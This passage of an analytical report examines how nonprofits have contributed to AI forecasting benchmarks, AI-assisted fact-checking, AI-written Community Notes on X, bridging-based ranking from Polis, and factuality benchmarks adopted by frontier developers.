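The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, runs the other main comparison with human experts, a benchmark called ForecastBench. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. A system from the start-up Cassi AI ranked first, with systems from xAI and Google DeepMind close behind. On the market questions, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast.

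"Indistinguishable" here means only that the data could not rule out equal skill. The p-values were 0.41 for Cassi and about 0.15 for the two frontier companies. The institute listed several reasons for caution, including that its superforecasters had last made forecasts in 2024.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a commercial interest here, pressed that last point in *Not So Fast*. It objected that the benchmark compared improving machines with a snapshot of humans who had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although experiments show that superforecasters do better in teams. It also complained that many of the "market" questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, were simple data questions unlike those its clients ask. Good Judgment also cited Metaculus' earlier results, in which professionals led by a large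 margin. The spring and summer results have since weakened that argument, and Metaculus' professionals, unlike the benchmark's human forecasters, work as a team and make new forecasts each season.

Its remaining objection has held up better. ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price for each market question, and one model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with those prices. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated the score a forecaster would get by repeating the price it was shown.

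| Forecaster, August 2026 | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own plain models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters (median) | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Seeing the price raised the plain models' scores by about 16 points, but they still did worse than if they had copied it. Of 527 entries, 442 scored significantly below the price, and Dominus found none that demonstrably beat it after correcting for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters did beat the price in separate tests. Dominus considers those tests fair because other people had singled out both before the analysis. That defence is weaker for Cassi, because the institute had singled it out for leading the same table.

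This matters for counterfactual impact because, on questions that people already bet on, anyone can look up a market price for free, and that price beats most of these systems' forecasts. A forecasting tool adds much more on questions that no market covers. The institute planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in autumn 2026. That would address the complaint about the old human baseline, but not the one about the market price.

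### Who builds forecasters, and what a nonprofit can add

Hobbyists made seven of the top ten bots in spring 2026, including two of the top three. In Q2 2025 the top three outside bots came from students and hobbyists who reported between 16 and 80 hours of work each. These bots finished just ahead of those from the start-ups Goodheart Labs, Mantic and Lightning Rod. Several good bots are open source, including the Q2 2025 winner and the bot that came 11th in spring 2026, and Metaculus publishes the code for its own, so a newcomer can start from a bot that would have won prizes a year ago.

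The start-ups remain strong competitors. In spring 2026, Preseen had two bots in the top five and Mantic came fourth, though none of the top ten was clearly better than the others. These companies also already supply some of the public-interest forecasting that a nonprofit might want to do. In *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, publishes forecasts and reasoning from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch next to those of experts and Metaculus users.

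So a nonprofit that builds one more general forecasting bot is mostly substituting for tools that already exist. If its bot disappeared, its users could turn to a start-up, a free open-source bot, a market price or, with a modest loss of accuracy, a general-purpose assistant. A free aggregate of several good bots' forecasts would be more useful. Going by the spring results, it might gain 2 or 3 points over the best single bot, or about three months of model progress, and it would cost little to arrange.

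Nonprofits and public benefit companies have contributed more by testing forecasters than by building them. Start-ups can test their own systems on past events, but the answers easily leak into those tests, and customers have good reason to doubt the results. Others now run live benchmarks too, but professional human forecasts are harder to replace than the questions, because someone has to recruit good forecasters and pay them every season. Metaculus does this, and the Forecasting Research Institute describes ForecastBench as the only benchmark that compares AI with superforecasters. At least two frontier companies, xAI and Google DeepMind, have submitted entries to ForecastBench.

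Neither of them has much evidence about the questions that concern people worried about catastrophe. All of the spring tournament's questions resolved by May 2026, and a good record on car deliveries and petrol prices is weak evidence that a forecaster can judge the chance of a war or an AI disaster ten years away. Commercial forecasters have little reason to collect such forecasts, since few customers will pay for predictions that can't be checked until 2036. A nonprofit that wants a track record on five-year questions by 2031 has to ask them now, because better models won't shorten the wait.

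## Fact-checking tools beside assistants and platforms

Unlike forecasts, which events eventually settle, disputed claims need someone to check them. A fact-checker has to find a claim worth checking, gather evidence, reach a verdict, and get it to people who saw the claim. Nonprofits have written software mainly for finding claims. General-purpose assistants now gather evidence and give a verdict for anyone who asks. Whether people who saw the claim also see the verdict depends largely on the companies that own search engines and social networks.

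### Finding claims

Full Fact's software collects text from news sites, live television, podcasts and social media and splits it into sentences, about a third of a million on a typical weekday. A small language model labels each sentence by the kind of claim it makes and removes some kinds, such as predictions, which nobody can verify yet. The software sorts the remaining tens of thousands of claims by topic and scores how likely each is to be worth checking. It also alerts staff when an MP repeats a claim they have already checked. Full Fact licenses the tools to more than 40 organisations in 30 countries, which together work in three languages.

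The evidence that this helps comes from Full Fact itself. Its *How AI can help fact checkers* describes a case in which the software flagged a misreported study of prostate cancer screening. A fact-checker contacted the study's author, who corrected the report, and a newspaper then corrected its story. Full Fact's *Strengthening Arab fact checking* describes a survey of Arabic-language organisations that used the tools. Beforehand, only one could do its daily media monitoring in under an hour. Afterwards, eight could extract claims from interviews and speeches in that time, though the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. Full Fact's software became the main tool for the job at five of the organisations.

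Meedan, a nonprofit that makes software for newsrooms, relies on the public to submit claims instead. Fact-checkers use its open-source program Check to run tiplines, which are accounts on WhatsApp and similar services where people forward messages they find suspicious. Check groups messages that make the same claim and can send back a fact check if one exists. Tiplines can pick up rumours from private chats, which monitoring software can't read. Hive Mind's *Monitoring digital threats to information integrity with AI supported tools* describes tiplines as a source of better claims with more context, but they cover only what people choose to send in.

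ChatGPT checks a claim only when a user asks, so somebody first has to notice the claim and doubt it. So many people do this on X that their questions have become useful data. Between February and September 2025, X users made 1,555,275 English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and a rival bot from Perplexity, according to a count cited in *Fact-check?* (2026). X now treats a reply such as "@grok is this true?" as a sign that a post may need a correction, according to members of its staff (Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*).

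A competent programmer could probably rebuild much of Full Fact's software around a current model in a few weeks. Full Fact itself now matches claims with generative AI, which needs far fewer examples and so is easier to adapt to new languages. News Machines' *How Full Fact scales human fact checking with AI* describes a prototype that uses Google's Gemini to find harmful health claims in long videos. A newcomer would find it harder to reproduce Full Fact's archive of checked claims, which has taken more than a decade to build.

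### Evidence and verdicts

Full Fact's journalists often do the research for a verdict offline, whereas Grok usually answers within seconds. *Fact-check?* tested Grok's accuracy against three professional fact-checkers, who rated 188 posts that users had asked about. Grok 3 agreed with a given fact-checker 57.9% of the time, about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (59.3%). An earlier version, *@Grok Is This True?*, used 100 posts and found a wider gap, with 54.5% agreement for Grok, 57.7% for Perplexity's bot and 64.0% among the fact-checkers. The two bots gave opposite verdicts on 13.6% of the posts they both rated.

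Agreement of 59% among professionals is low, probably because many posts mix fact with opinion or leave out context, and people judge such posts differently. When experts disagree about four posts in ten, a model much better than Grok 3 might score hardly any higher on this kind of test.

Another study set 15 models the stricter task of matching PolitiFact's ratings on a six-label scale. It used more than 6,000 claims that the American fact-checking organisation had rated over 18 years. The models did poorly alone and better when the researchers supplied selected evidence, according to Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*. The quality of a model's verdict therefore depends a good deal on whether someone has already published reliable evidence that the model can find.

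Often nobody has fact-checked a new claim yet. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) analysed about 130,000 posts from the first days of that war and found Grok's answers inaccurate and contradictory. In February 2026 Full Fact began a more systematic trial. Its reporters asked Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models a neutrally worded question about a claim just before publishing a fact check of it, and again after publication.

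In the first five months, Full Fact recorded 39 major errors, 33 of them before publication and 6 after. At least 27 of the 33 were about pictures or video, such as a fake photograph of a plane window or old footage presented as new. Grok made mistakes in 23 of the 33 cases, ChatGPT in 9 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest of the Gemini models, in 7. Full Fact did not publish the number of questions it asked, so readers can't calculate an error rate from these counts.

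The companies objected to Full Fact's method. OpenAI pointed out that Full Fact had used the API, not the consumer version of ChatGPT, and had sent links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. Google called the Gemini models out of date and said its website consistently debunked the same claims when retested. The complaint about age is fair for the two older models but weaker for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google also ran its retest after Full Fact had contacted the company, when Gemini could probably find the fact checks online.

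Assistants do give better answers when they find published fact-checks. After Full Fact published its articles on the plane window and on a miscaptioned Green Party video, every model that had been wrong gave the correct answer. Grok and one Gemini model cited Full Fact's articles when they debunked a fake picture of burning ambulances. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) examined a year of Grok's replies and found that some relied on the Persian-language fact-checker Factnameh. Readers who get the answer from an assistant may never visit the website of the small organisation that did the work behind it.

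### Bots that write notes on X

Outside builders can also use AI to write for Community Notes on X, where volunteers propose short corrections and X displays those rated helpful by people who usually disagree. Even before X began admitting AI-written notes in September 2025, volunteers proposed far more notes than raters could evaluate. More than 90% of 1.76 million notes written between January 2021 and March 2025 never appeared (Chopra, 2025, *More than 90% of X's Community Notes are never published*).

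To enter a bot, a developer registers an X account that isn't already a contributor. The bot then writes practice notes on posts that users have flagged, and software checks the latest 50. At least 95% must contain working links, and at least 98% must pass a filter for abuse. The software also predicts whether raters would find the notes relevant and free of opinion, and compares the predictions with those for notes that X has displayed. Miller and colleagues report that 65 accounts started this process, 32 published notes and 19 of those are still active.

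A bot's daily limit then depends on its hit rate. This is the number of its notes that X displays minus the number that raters reject, divided by the number of its recent notes with enough ratings. If X displays 15 of 100 such notes and raters reject 5, the hit rate is 10% and the bot can work up to 50 notes a day. At 20%, it can write 500. Human volunteers rate AI notes the same way as other notes, and the rating form labels the AI notes as AI-generated.

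Young's *World's First AI Community Note* describes the bot behind the first AI note that raters approved. The bot sends a flagged post to Perplexity for research. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 then writes the note, checks that the linked page supports it, and discards notes on posts that are sarcastic or mostly right. Young reports that people saw the bot's notes more than 700,000 times in three weeks. The investor Jaan Tallinn and the Future of Life Foundation funded the bot. The foundation's 2025 announcement, *FLF Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning*, invited people to build prototypes of similar tools.

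Young doubts that the team would have done the work without these funders. That is good evidence that the money changed what the team did, but weaker evidence that it changed what users of X saw. X had already built a way for AI accounts to write notes, and eight were doing so within about 80 days of launch, according to Indicator's *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes*. Without Young's bot, another bot would probably have had the first approved note within weeks.

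Two studies comparing AI notes with human ones seem to contradict each other. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026), a study for the free-market think tank R Street, covers 31,464 notes by 24 bots from the programme's first seven months. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own bot for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with human notes on the same posts.

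| Comparison | AI notes displayed | Human notes displayed |
|---|---|---|
| R Street: all notes, September 2025 to March 2026 | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Li and Bakker: notes on the same posts | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Li and Bakker: same posts, counting only raters who rated every note | 2.4% | 1.9% |

The human average in R Street's data includes notes on obscure posts that few people rate, while bots choose from posts that users have already flagged. Where volunteers and the bot wrote notes on the same posts, the volunteers wrote first in 66% of cases and received a median of 51 ratings per note, compared with 22 for the bot. When Li and Bakker kept only the raters who had seen every note on a post, the AI notes earned slightly higher helpfulness scores. The remaining difference in how many notes X would have displayed could be due to chance. These results suggest that a well-built bot writes notes at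 least as good as the average volunteer's.

The bots' most common fault is correcting posts that need no correction. Half of the "not helpful" ratings on AI notes included the complaint that the note wasn't needed, often because the post was a joke. Li and Bakker's bot also had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, where the assistants in Full Fact's trial did badly. Quality varies between bots too. CJR found that one bot wrote a note that didn't seem to account for Donald Trump's second term, though raters kept the note from appearing.

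In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of the Community Notes visible on X, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*. Most of those accounts probably belonged to X, although the article described the people behind them as a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers. According to Miller and colleagues' paper, published four months later, X's own bot, the Community Writer, runs on several accounts and wrote 52% of the notes displayed in June.

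X's bot has the same daily limits as outside bots, and X has published the bot's code. But one of the bot's two writing models is a version of Grok with extra training on Community Notes data, while X's terms forbid developers from training a frontier model on X's content. Outside bots now supply only a small part of the displayed notes, probably less than a tenth. If an outside bot disappeared, X's bot or a volunteer would cover many of the same posts.

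The AI notes as a whole seem to have increased coverage. The number of notes displayed each day has risen 86% since the programme began, and in June, 42% of posts with a displayed note had no note proposed by a human. Notes also appear to reduce sharing. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared.

Grok may instead have reduced activity in X's Community Notes. Indicator's *Grok is this true* reports that requests for notes, contributors, proposed notes and ratings all fell in the three months after X let users tag Grok. One research team suspects that people ask Grok instead of writing notes, but its data don't establish the cause. If the team is right, fact-checks often reach fewer people, because everyone who sees a post sees its note, while *Fact-check?* cites an analysis of 169,137 exchanges in which Grok's replies often reached only small audiences.

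### Getting the verdict seen

Meta used to pay independent organisations to check posts on Facebook and Instagram, and often showed fact-checked posts to fewer people. On 7 January 2025 it announced that it would replace this programme in the United States with notes written by users (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, *The trust-consensus paradox*, 2025). Meta's notes don't affect how widely a post spreads, according to Platformer's *How Meta's take on Community Notes misses the mark*. The old programme has continued outside the United States. Full Fact's list of funders shows that the charity received £342,712 from the programme in 2025, about a ninth of its income.

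Google had also helped fact-checkers by displaying their ratings in search results. Fact-checkers could add a tag called ClaimReview to an article, which identified the claim and their rating in a form Google's software could read. According to Full Fact, fact checks appeared more than 4 billion times in Google Search in 2019. Google dropped the feature in mid-2025, and Full Fact's *The web just got a little harder to trust* complains that fact-checkers had no warning. Full Fact, which is hardly a neutral judge of Google's motives, blames the race to develop AI-generated content and pressure from the American government.

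Google decided to stop funding AAP FactCheck in Australia, UTS (2025) reported on 31 July. On 16 October, Full Fact (2025) announced that Google had also ended its support for the charity. Google and funds it supports had provided more than £1 million of Full Fact's £2.9 million income in 2024, including £443,482 for the AI software (Tobitt, in *Cost cuts and new donors help Full Fact weather loss*). Google had funded Full Fact's early work on automation since 2016. The charity cut 11 posts, about a quarter of its total, at the end of 2025, and a new foundation grant won't fill the whole gap, Press Gazette reports. Full Fact's 2025 income was still £3.05 million, partly because some of Google's money arrived that year, so the loss should be clearer in the 2026 accounts.

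These decisions limited the reach of Full Fact's work more than any rival tool has. A better claim finder would not have restored the search display or the salaries. The tools are still spreading, and Full Fact offered them to American newsrooms before the 2026 midterm elections, according to an International Fact-Checking Network newsletter. But a small newsroom's licence fee can't easily replace a Google grant.

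### What the assistants leave undone

An assistant can already replace a fact-checking website for someone who doubts a well-documented claim in English. It responds immediately to the exact claim, and the agreement figures for Grok 3 suggest that it would often agree with a professional fact-checker. Better models have come out since, which strengthens the case. If a nonprofit built another chatbot for checking claims, people would mostly be using it in place of ChatGPT.

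New local claims are harder for assistants to check, because the evidence may not be online until somebody phones a council or finds the original video. In Full Fact's trial, Grok identified a Gujarati community event in Blackburn as a council meeting, and Gemini 3.1 Pro mistook a religious procession in Poland for a protest in Southampton. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) likewise gives human note writers the advantage on breaking news and niche topics. Newer models may recognise more footage, but they can't cite a council's denial before the council has issued one.

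The case for fact-checking tools in small languages is plausible but mostly untested. Indicator found that the languages of AI-written notes reflect how operators set up their bots, and the count of requests to Grok covers only English. Nonprofits haven't filled this gap either. Full Fact, for example, covers only three languages. Generative AI should make it cheaper to add more, if someone pays for local staff to reach the verdicts.

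An independent organisation can also go back to the source of an error. When Full Fact investigated the claim that Britain has the world's 12th largest "female health gap", its software helped show how widely people had repeated it. The libraries of both Houses of Parliament, the *Lancet* and the *BMJ* were among those that issued corrections, according to Full Fact's review of 2025. Grok could have told a thousand users that the claim was wrong without any of those publishers correcting it. The same company also owns Grok and X, so a user who asks Grok about a post on X relies on that company to judge content on its own platform.

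The evidence for this is moderate at best. The agreement study used 188 posts and a model from early 2025, and Full Fact's trial counted errors but not the number of questions asked. Nobody has published a large test of current consumer assistants on claims that were still new. Full Fact, which is developing a benchmark for language models, could learn much of this from its existing trial by recording every question it asks and using the products the public uses. The share of answers that change from wrong to right after Full Fact publishes a fact check would directly estimate what the fact check added. A control group of claims that Full Fact chose not to write about would show how many answers improve anyway.

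## How designs, benchmarks and people move into large products

More than 200 million people in the United States saw a Community Note on Facebook, Instagram or Threads in July 2026, according to company figures in Mündges's *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (2026). In 2015, a small project called Polis was already looking for statements that opposing groups both supported. If the social networks got that idea from Polis, the project has had most of its effect through products it does not own. A benchmark can have influence in the same way once a frontier developer starts reporting its scores, and so can a person who takes an idea to a new job. In each case, it is hard to find out whether the company would have done the same thing anyway.

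### How bridging picks a note

On a divided site, a simple vote lets the larger camp push through any note that suits it. Bridging-based ranking instead rewards a note when people who usually disagree both rate it helpful. Twitter, as X was then called, developed its version for a pilot called Birdwatch, which later became Community Notes. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the method. It starts with a large table of raters and notes, mostly blank, in which 1 means "helpful" and 0 means "not helpful". It then looks for the numbers that best predict the ratings in the table:

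predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

- μ is the general tendency to rate notes helpful.
- iᵤ is how lenient rater u is.
- fᵤ and fₙ are the positions of the rater and the note on a line of viewpoints. Their product is positive when both are on the same side.
- iₙ is the helpfulness of the note that leniency and viewpoint can't explain. This is the note's score.

Nobody tells the algorithm how people vote in elections. It works out their positions from their past ratings.

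In an example with invented numbers, seven people rate three notes. A to F usually vote alike and G usually votes the other way, so the algorithm places A to F at +1 and G at −1. All seven are equally lenient, and μ is 0.4.

| Note | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | Helpful votes | fₙ | Score iₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 86% | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 71% | −0.17 | 0.43 |
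| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 14% | −0.50 | 0.10 |

For Note 1, the formula predicts 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1 for A and 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0 for G, which matches the votes. Viewpoint explains almost all of the note's support, so its score is low. Note 2 has fewer votes, but it has some from both sides, and the formula can only account for that by giving the note a higher score. Twitter displayed notes that scored at least 0.40, so only Note 2 would appear. Under the pilot's first rule, which required 84% of ratings to be "helpful", only Note 1 would have appeared.

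The real algorithm estimates all of these numbers together and ignores notes with fewer than five ratings and raters with fewer than ten. It penalises large values of μ, iᵤ and iₙ five times as heavily as large viewpoint values, so it attributes votes to viewpoint where possible before raising a note's iₙ.

### Did the idea come from Polis?

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister and a longtime advocate of Polis, has said that Community Notes was "heavily inspired by Polis in Taiwan" (Tang) and, another time, that it was "partly inspired by the Polis algorithm" (Tang). The dates are consistent with either statement.

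| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2015 | Taiwanese organisers use Polis in the debate over Uber |
| Late 2019 | Keith Coleman starts work at Twitter on the idea that became Birdwatch |
| January 2021 | The Birdwatch pilot opens with the 84% rule |
| December 2021 | Twitter compares ranking algorithms in a survey |
| October 2022 | Notes appear to all users in the United States |
| January 2025 | Meta announces its own version |
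| July 2025 | TikTok starts Footnotes, a similar feature |

The people who built Community Notes describe its origins differently. In Coleman, Baxter and Tang's *How Community Notes reduce viral misinformation* (2026), Tang asked on stage how it began, and Coleman talked about following the 2016 election on Twitter and about professional fact-checks that took two to four days. In Baxter, Coleman and colleagues' *The Making of Community Notes*, the team names Wikipedia as its evidence that crowdsourcing could work quickly and at scale. Baxter, the engineer who led the work on the algorithm, spent a lot of time on variants of PageRank, Google's original method of ranking web pages, before choosing bridging because it performed best in tests.

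Wojcik and colleagues cite Polis as one of a few existing applications of bridging, and note that Birdwatch places everyone on a continuous line instead of sorting them into groups. The citation shows that the team knew about Polis by 2022, but not that it got the idea there. Researchers coined the term "bridging-based ranking" at about the same time and used Birdwatch as an example, so that work didn't prompt the design.

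Twitter would probably have arrived at something similar without Polis. Baxter had worked on recommender systems, where factoring a table of ratings is a standard technique. The team had also decided to publish its code and data, which would make a simple vote count easy to manipulate. Polis may have made the idea seem more credible or led Twitter to adopt it a little sooner, but the records don't show that it did either.

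A small influence could still be valuable at this scale. If Polis brought notes on Meta's platforms forward by one day, it would add about 6.5 million user-months at July's audience. Seeing a note does much less good than having a research assistant for a month. But even if each user-month of notes were worth a thousandth as much, that day would be worth 6,500 user-months of a research tool, more than half of the invented literature tool's 10,800.

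### What the rule achieved

Twitter's experiments are the best evidence on what bridging adds. In the December 2021 survey, people who saw notes chosen by bridging algorithms were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by the 84% rule, the figure was 22%. People also found the bridging notes more helpful, by about 3 percentage points among Democrats and 10 among Republicans. Twitter used this survey to pick its algorithm, so the chosen algorithm's margin probably includes some luck. In a new survey in April 2022, the effect was 26%, but Twitter did not retest the 84% rule.

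In a later experiment on the site, Twitter showed notes to some users and hid them from others. Users who saw the notes were 25% to 34% less likely to like or retweet the post. In later studies, outside researchers estimated that notes cut reposts by about half, according to Baxter.

Many notes appear too late to have that effect on most of a post's audience. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, published in March 2026 by the body Meta set up to review its content decisions, cites an average delay of 26 hours for notes on X. It also cites a study in which 74% of misleading posts with an accurate proposed note never displayed the note. Bridging makes it hard for one camp to get a false note shown, but it also lets a hostile camp block a true one. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes* reports that in March 2025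 a Telegram channel asked its subscribers to rate down a note on one of the channel's own posts on X.

### What changed when Meta copied it

X's influence on Meta is well documented, because Meta told the Oversight Board that it built its system with X's open-source algorithm. Without X, Meta might still have ended its American fact-checking programme in January 2025, but it would have needed another replacement and probably more time to build one.

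Meta left out some of what makes X's version easy to check. X publishes its code, notes and ratings, so anyone can rerun the calculation. *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (December 2025) criticised Meta and TikTok for providing no comparable data. Meta has told the Oversight Board that it plans to publish such data, but in March 2026 even the Board had only confidential headline figures.

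Meta also imposes weaker consequences on people who post falsehoods. X no longer lets users earn money from a post that has a note, but a note on Meta doesn't reduce the poster's earnings or reach.

A correction on Meta also seems less likely to reach other copies of the same falsehood. Meta's contributors produced just over 50,000 notes in about a year and a half. In the European Union, where the old fact-checking programme still runs, Meta labelled 49.3 million pieces of content in 2025. Mündges, who coordinates a European network of fact-checkers and so has an interest in the comparison, attributes most of the gap to software that applied each verdict to matching posts, and says that every copy of a post needs its own note. Baxter says that on X, a note can appear instantly on a post that shares a link, image or video with one that already has a note.

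The European figure counts every copy and covers a larger population, so it exaggerates the difference in effort. Meta says it now labels twice as many American posts a day as it did under the old programme, but the notes cover different posts. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found notes on 3.0% of the Instagram posts that the American bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. The equivalent figure for X was 20.5%. Some of the Instagram posts without a note made false claims about children's vaccines and election fraud.

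The copy also allows notes on anyone's public posts, including those of politicians, whose speech Meta exempted from fact-checking under the old programme. In *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, Mantzarlis (2026) found that notes did appear on politicians' posts in the November 2026 midterm elections, though they weren't always fact-checks.

The algorithm may work less well in other countries. Twitter's team placed viewpoints on a single line because adding a second barely improved the fit to its American data. The line represents whatever division best explains how people rate notes, which may not be political. An expert who advised the Oversight Board pointed out that contributors in another country might divide over a football star. The algorithm would then reward notes that both sets of fans liked, and a note that one ethnic or religious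 group found misleading could still pass.

### Polis inside AI companies

Polis has a better-documented influence on a frontier developer's model. Anthropic trains Claude partly by having it judge its own answers against a list of written principles, which the company calls a constitution. In 2023, Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project used Polis to ask about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for an AI chatbot. Collective Constitutional AI, as the project was called, collected 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes. The researchers turned the statements with support across opinion groups into a constitution and trained a small Claude model on it. This model did about as well on language and mathematics tests as one trained on Anthropic's own principles, and showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories.

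About half of the public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's, so the company could have written much of the list without the public. One principle did reach a product. Anthropic's documentation for Claude 3, released in March 2024, credited the exercise as the source of a new principle on respect for people with disabilities. That credit is the kind of evidence needed to show influence, but this was one principle among dozens, and a user would have trouble noticing the difference.

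Jigsaw, a unit of Google, built the open-source Sensemaker tools, which use Google's Gemini models to sort thousands of statements by topic and summarise where people agree. In early 2025 nearly 8,000 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, cast more than a million votes on Polis about the future of their area, and Sensemaker summarised the results. Polis and the local organisers still recruited participants and collected the votes, so Sensemaker made Polis more useful without replacing it. Polis's own team could have paid for access to a language model to write the summaries, and others would probably have built a similar tool soon after language models made it easy.

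### Benchmarks in release notes

Benchmarks are easier to trace into large products than designs are, because a company that reports a score has to name the test. In 2021 researchers at Oxford and OpenAI published TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tempt people into popular misconceptions, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. The largest models they tested were generally the least truthful, because they were better at imitating what people write. OpenAI reported TruthfulQA results in 2022 for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, and again in its GPT-4 report in March 2023. Meta reported results for Llama 2 that July.

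One of TruthfulQA's three authors worked at OpenAI, so it was not entirely an outside test. FActScore, which the University of Washington and others published in 2023, is a clearer example. It splits a model-written biography into single facts and measures the share that Wikipedia supports. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it cited results on FActScore and on LongFact, a factuality test from its rival Google DeepMind, as evidence that the model made fewer things up.

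These records show that companies used the tests, but not that the tests made the models more truthful. GPT-4 was hardly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA before OpenAI trained it on human feedback, and much better afterwards. But that training had many purposes, and customers would have complained about invented facts even without a benchmark. OpenAI also released its own factual test, SimpleQA, in October 2024, which suggests that it would have measured factual accuracy even without outside help.

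Evidence of influence would be stronger if a company said it used a test as a training target, or if models improved faster on a skill after someone published a benchmark for it. Researchers could check for faster improvement using old open-weight models, which anyone can still run. They could write new questions on two skills, only one of which has a well-known benchmark, and give them to a model from each year since 2021. If progress on the benchmarked skill sped up after the benchmark appeared and progress on the other skill didn't, the benchmark probably helped. If models did much better on the published questions than on new ones of the same kind, the developers had probably trained for the test or let its answers into the training data.

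A company can also raise its model's score on a test without improving the ability the test is meant to measure. A 2025 analysis showed that simple rules could pick the right answer to about 80% of TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions from the answer options alone. A developer that trained hard on those questions would have taught its model to recognise the style of a correct answer.

The ForecastBench entries from xAI and Google DeepMind suggest that both companies want people to compare them on forecasting. In an essay for Forethought, Finnveden argues that such tests can have lasting effects because people keep working to beat them, and expects them to show decision-makers how good the models have become. Forethought has since suggested that smaller organisations with good incentives concentrate on public evaluation, which may be cheaper than building the tools and could give the large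 companies a reason to improve theirs. The case is strongest for tests whose answers are expensive to obtain, because a company has less reason to pay for those itself.

### Demonstrations and people

Finnveden distinguishes between direct and indirect projects. A direct project improves epistemic tools or the rules around them, and its value depends on those improvements lasting. An indirect project uses a prototype, a test or an argument to show that AI will soon be very good at finding things out, so that governments and AI companies prepare and invest. Finnveden thinks indirect projects are much easier. Builders can tell quickly whether a demonstration works, and once it has persuaded someone, it does not matter if the method is useless with the next generation of models or a richer company pushes the team aside. An early prototype also starts to build a track record that can later help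 people judge how far to trust such systems.

Finnveden is only moderately enthusiastic, because executives may pay little attention to a demonstration in one field. They may be influenced more by how clever the latest model seems in general, by its scores on other tests, or by how fast AI is changing the world. Human forecasting is a discouraging precedent, since few organisations have adopted it despite evidence that it works. Finnveden expects AI forecasting to do better, partly because AI companies already measure their models numerically and wouldn't have to change their culture to score probabilities.

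Release dates are weak evidence at best that one product influenced another. PaperQA2 came out about five months before OpenAI's Deep Research. That left little time to notice the prototype and build a public product, and OpenAI had been training models to search the web and cite sources since 2021. The dates would be the same if OpenAI had never heard of PaperQA2. An email or interview in which an OpenAI manager credited the prototype would be much better evidence.

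The essay also argues for starting epistemic projects inside the AI companies. Staff there could plan around unreleased models, and their colleagues are among the people whose decisions Finnveden most wants to improve. If outside tools become uncompetitive, someone in the company will already be working on the problem. An outside team could get some of the same benefits by consulting company staff and interesting them in starting a similar project later. The main worry in 2024 was that models might not be good enough to be useful yet, or that making them useful would take a lot of tedious work that the next model would make unnecessary. The first worry has faded as models have improved.

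Community Notes, which began as Birdwatch, had an outside adviser working inside its team. The adviser, Emily Thai, was a consultant placed there by a University of Chicago centre that applies behavioural science to social problems. Baxter and colleagues say Thai worked on the form that contributors use to rate notes and helped to run an advisory board of academics. Research on online communities suggested starting small and building up good habits. The pilot opened with 500 people, whereas new features at Twitter often started with 1% of users, or a couple of million. The team later made contributors anonymous, partly because of academic findings and partly because volunteers didn't want their names attached to a correction of the president. Twitter's engineers were cautious themselves and might have made the same choices, but the team's own account credits the outside advice, which is stronger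 evidence of influence than there is for Polis.

Ought, the laboratory that Elicit grew out of, shows how hard it can be to tell which way an idea moved between a nonprofit and a frontier developer. William Saunders led a study there, published in 2020, of whether people could judge an argument by checking its steps separately. By 2022 he was at OpenAI, leading work on models that write critiques to help people find flaws in an answer. But Ought had based much of its research on the ideas of Paul Christiano, who then worked at OpenAI, and in 2018 OpenAI researchers had already proposed having two AIs debate in front of a human judge. Saunders probably brought skill and experience to a project that OpenAI would have started anyway.

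### What a company can take away

Companies copy the parts of a design that suit them and can drop some later. Meta wanted an alternative to professional fact-checkers, and community notes gave it one without requiring it to limit anyone's reach. X used to ask volunteers whether many people would believe a misleading post and whether it could do considerable harm, but removed those questions in 2024, as Full Fact (2025) pointed out to the Oversight Board. The contributors have also changed, with AI accounts now writing about half of the notes X displays, according to Indicator.

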